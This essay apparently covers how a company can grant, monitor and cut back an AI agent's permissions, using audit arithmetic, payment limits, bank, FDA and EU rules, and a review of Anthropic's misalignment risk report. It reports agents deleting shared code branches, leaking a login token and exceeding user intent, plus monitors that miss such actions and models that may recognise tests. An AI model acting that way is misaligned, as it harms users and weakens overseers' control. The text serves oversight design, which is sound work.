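To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent with evidence that expires after 13 weeks, the clerk has to check about 231 invoices a week and find no serious failure. The number drops to about 115 a week if the evidence lasts 26 weeks, and 58 if it lasts a year.

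A later expiry date for evidence saves work but assumes that conditions stay the same for longer. Verint has had to replace its models about every 12 months, so a year of its evidence would often include two models. With 100 audits a week and a 13-week expiry, the invoice company can support an upper bound of only about 0.23 percent on its failure rate. It may have to accept that figure and limit the damage from each failure.

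### Why limits can matter more than accuracy

An agent's most accurate work can also be its most expensive. These invented figures compare three actions:

| Action | Share wrong | Cost of a mistake | Share recovered | Loss per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an invoice under a budget heading | 5% | $10 | None | $500 |
| Paying an invoice | 2% | $390 | Half | $3,900 |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 0.2% | $20,000 | None | $40,000 |

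The agent makes 25 times as many mistakes when filing invoices as when changing bank details, but its mistakes with bank details cost 80 times as much. Averaging accuracy across all three tasks would hide this difference.

Limits work even if nobody notices that the agent has got worse. The company can program the payment tool to reject any payment that would bring the total paid on an order above the order's value. If the agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice, the tool blocks the second payment. The company can also apply the $5,000 limit to each order instead of each payment, so the agent cannot avoid it by splitting an invoice. Neither rule would stop the agent from paying for the two missing chairs, because $2,340 is within both limits.

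A delay can make a payment easier to reverse. Suppose the tool holds each payment for two days before releasing it. A nightly comparison of supplier codes would reveal a new code within one day, leaving the clerk time to cancel the affected payments. If invoices are due in 30 days, the delay does almost no harm. However, the delay offers little protection against a slow decline that audits take weeks to detect.

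Some actions have no such waiting period. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate versions of the code, from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal group of computers. A company can restore a deleted branch if somebody has a copy, but it cannot be sure that nobody has read a leaked token, so the sensible response is to cancel the token and issue a new one.

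### The case for fewer approvals

Approvals take time that the clerk could spend on better checks. A clerk with five hours a week for 1,000 invoices has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the delivery record. Such quick approvals would probably become a formality, as approvals did for many users of Claude Code. In the same five hours, the clerk could check 100 invoices properly, which would give the company an estimate of the error rate.

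Cutting permissions often can also do harm. If every small edit to a tool sends all payments back to the clerk for a month, staff have a reason to put off useful changes or make them without telling anyone. After a minor edit, such as renaming inputs, which did little harm in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, the company could run the test cases and leave permissions alone if they pass.

An automated check can replace some approvals. Anthropic tested its full check on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 percent.

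Anthropic says the check is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission requests, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action. It does not recommend using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The argument for fewer approvals is therefore strongest for work that is easy to undo, such as editing code in a project with saved versions, and weakest for payments to new bank accounts.

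### Banks and medical devices

American bank regulators have long dealt with models that go out of date. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change.

Banks should normally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need it sooner, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, much like the third level of permission in the invoice example. A bank that wants to use a model for a new purpose should consider further analysis and review its controls.

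The guidance also recommends "effective challenge," meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get changes made. At the invoice company, the manager whose budget benefits from the agent should not decide alone whether to widen its permissions.

But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and it leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It also excludes rule-based programs with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it would probably not have covered a rule base like MATIAS, which assessed farm loans. The guidance is not binding, although regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including agentic ones.

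The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the problem of frequent updates more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device's AI software. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still require one. The agency's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

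The invoice company could write a similar plan for its agent:

- If the AI developer releases a new version of the same model, the company runs the test cases and a one-week trial. The agent keeps its permissions if the new version makes no serious failure and no more ordinary mistakes than the old one.
- If a supplier changes its invoice layout, the clerk checks its next ten invoices.
- If the company replaces the payment tool, the plan does not apply and all payments go back to approval.

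Agreeing on the pass mark in advance makes it harder to lower the standard once people are keen to switch. However, even if the clerk checks every invoice, a week of 1,000 invoices without a serious failure is only enough to support a serious failure rate below 0.3 percent. The plan therefore relies on weaker evidence for a small change than for the agent's first promotion. A company that rents a model also may not know that the model's developer has changed a server setting, whereas a device manufacturer decides when to update its own software.

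### The European Union's monitoring duties

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a system classed as high-risk must monitor it, and must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This legal duty to cut permissions has not yet taken effect.

According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

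| Type of high-risk system | Duties now begin |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would, so an employer has until December 2027 to prepare to monitor it. The Act does not specify how many cases to audit or what error rate requires suspension, so a company would have to work out both itself, as it would under the American bank guidance.

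### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Even a leading AI developer can find it hard to show that its monitoring is good enough. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low for its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

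Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

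The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change during its review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. The company judges that its safeguards would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if an unknown misalignment affected a model's behaviour generally. The report's listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities could change suddenly as they get larger.

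The reviewers' reasoning also matters for permissions, although these catastrophic risks are very different from a wrong payment for office chairs. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, the evidence for its safety does not carry over to a more capable replacement. And if nobody has shown that a monitor detects failures, a long period without alarms is weak evidence that no failures occurred. The invoice company can test its alarms with deliberate errors, but it is much harder to test for a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen.

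Commitments to cut back can also weaken over time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A manager at the invoice company might make the same argument the first time an automatic cut delays payments to an important supplier. The invoice company could allow exceptions but require a second person to approve each one, with a written reason and an end date.
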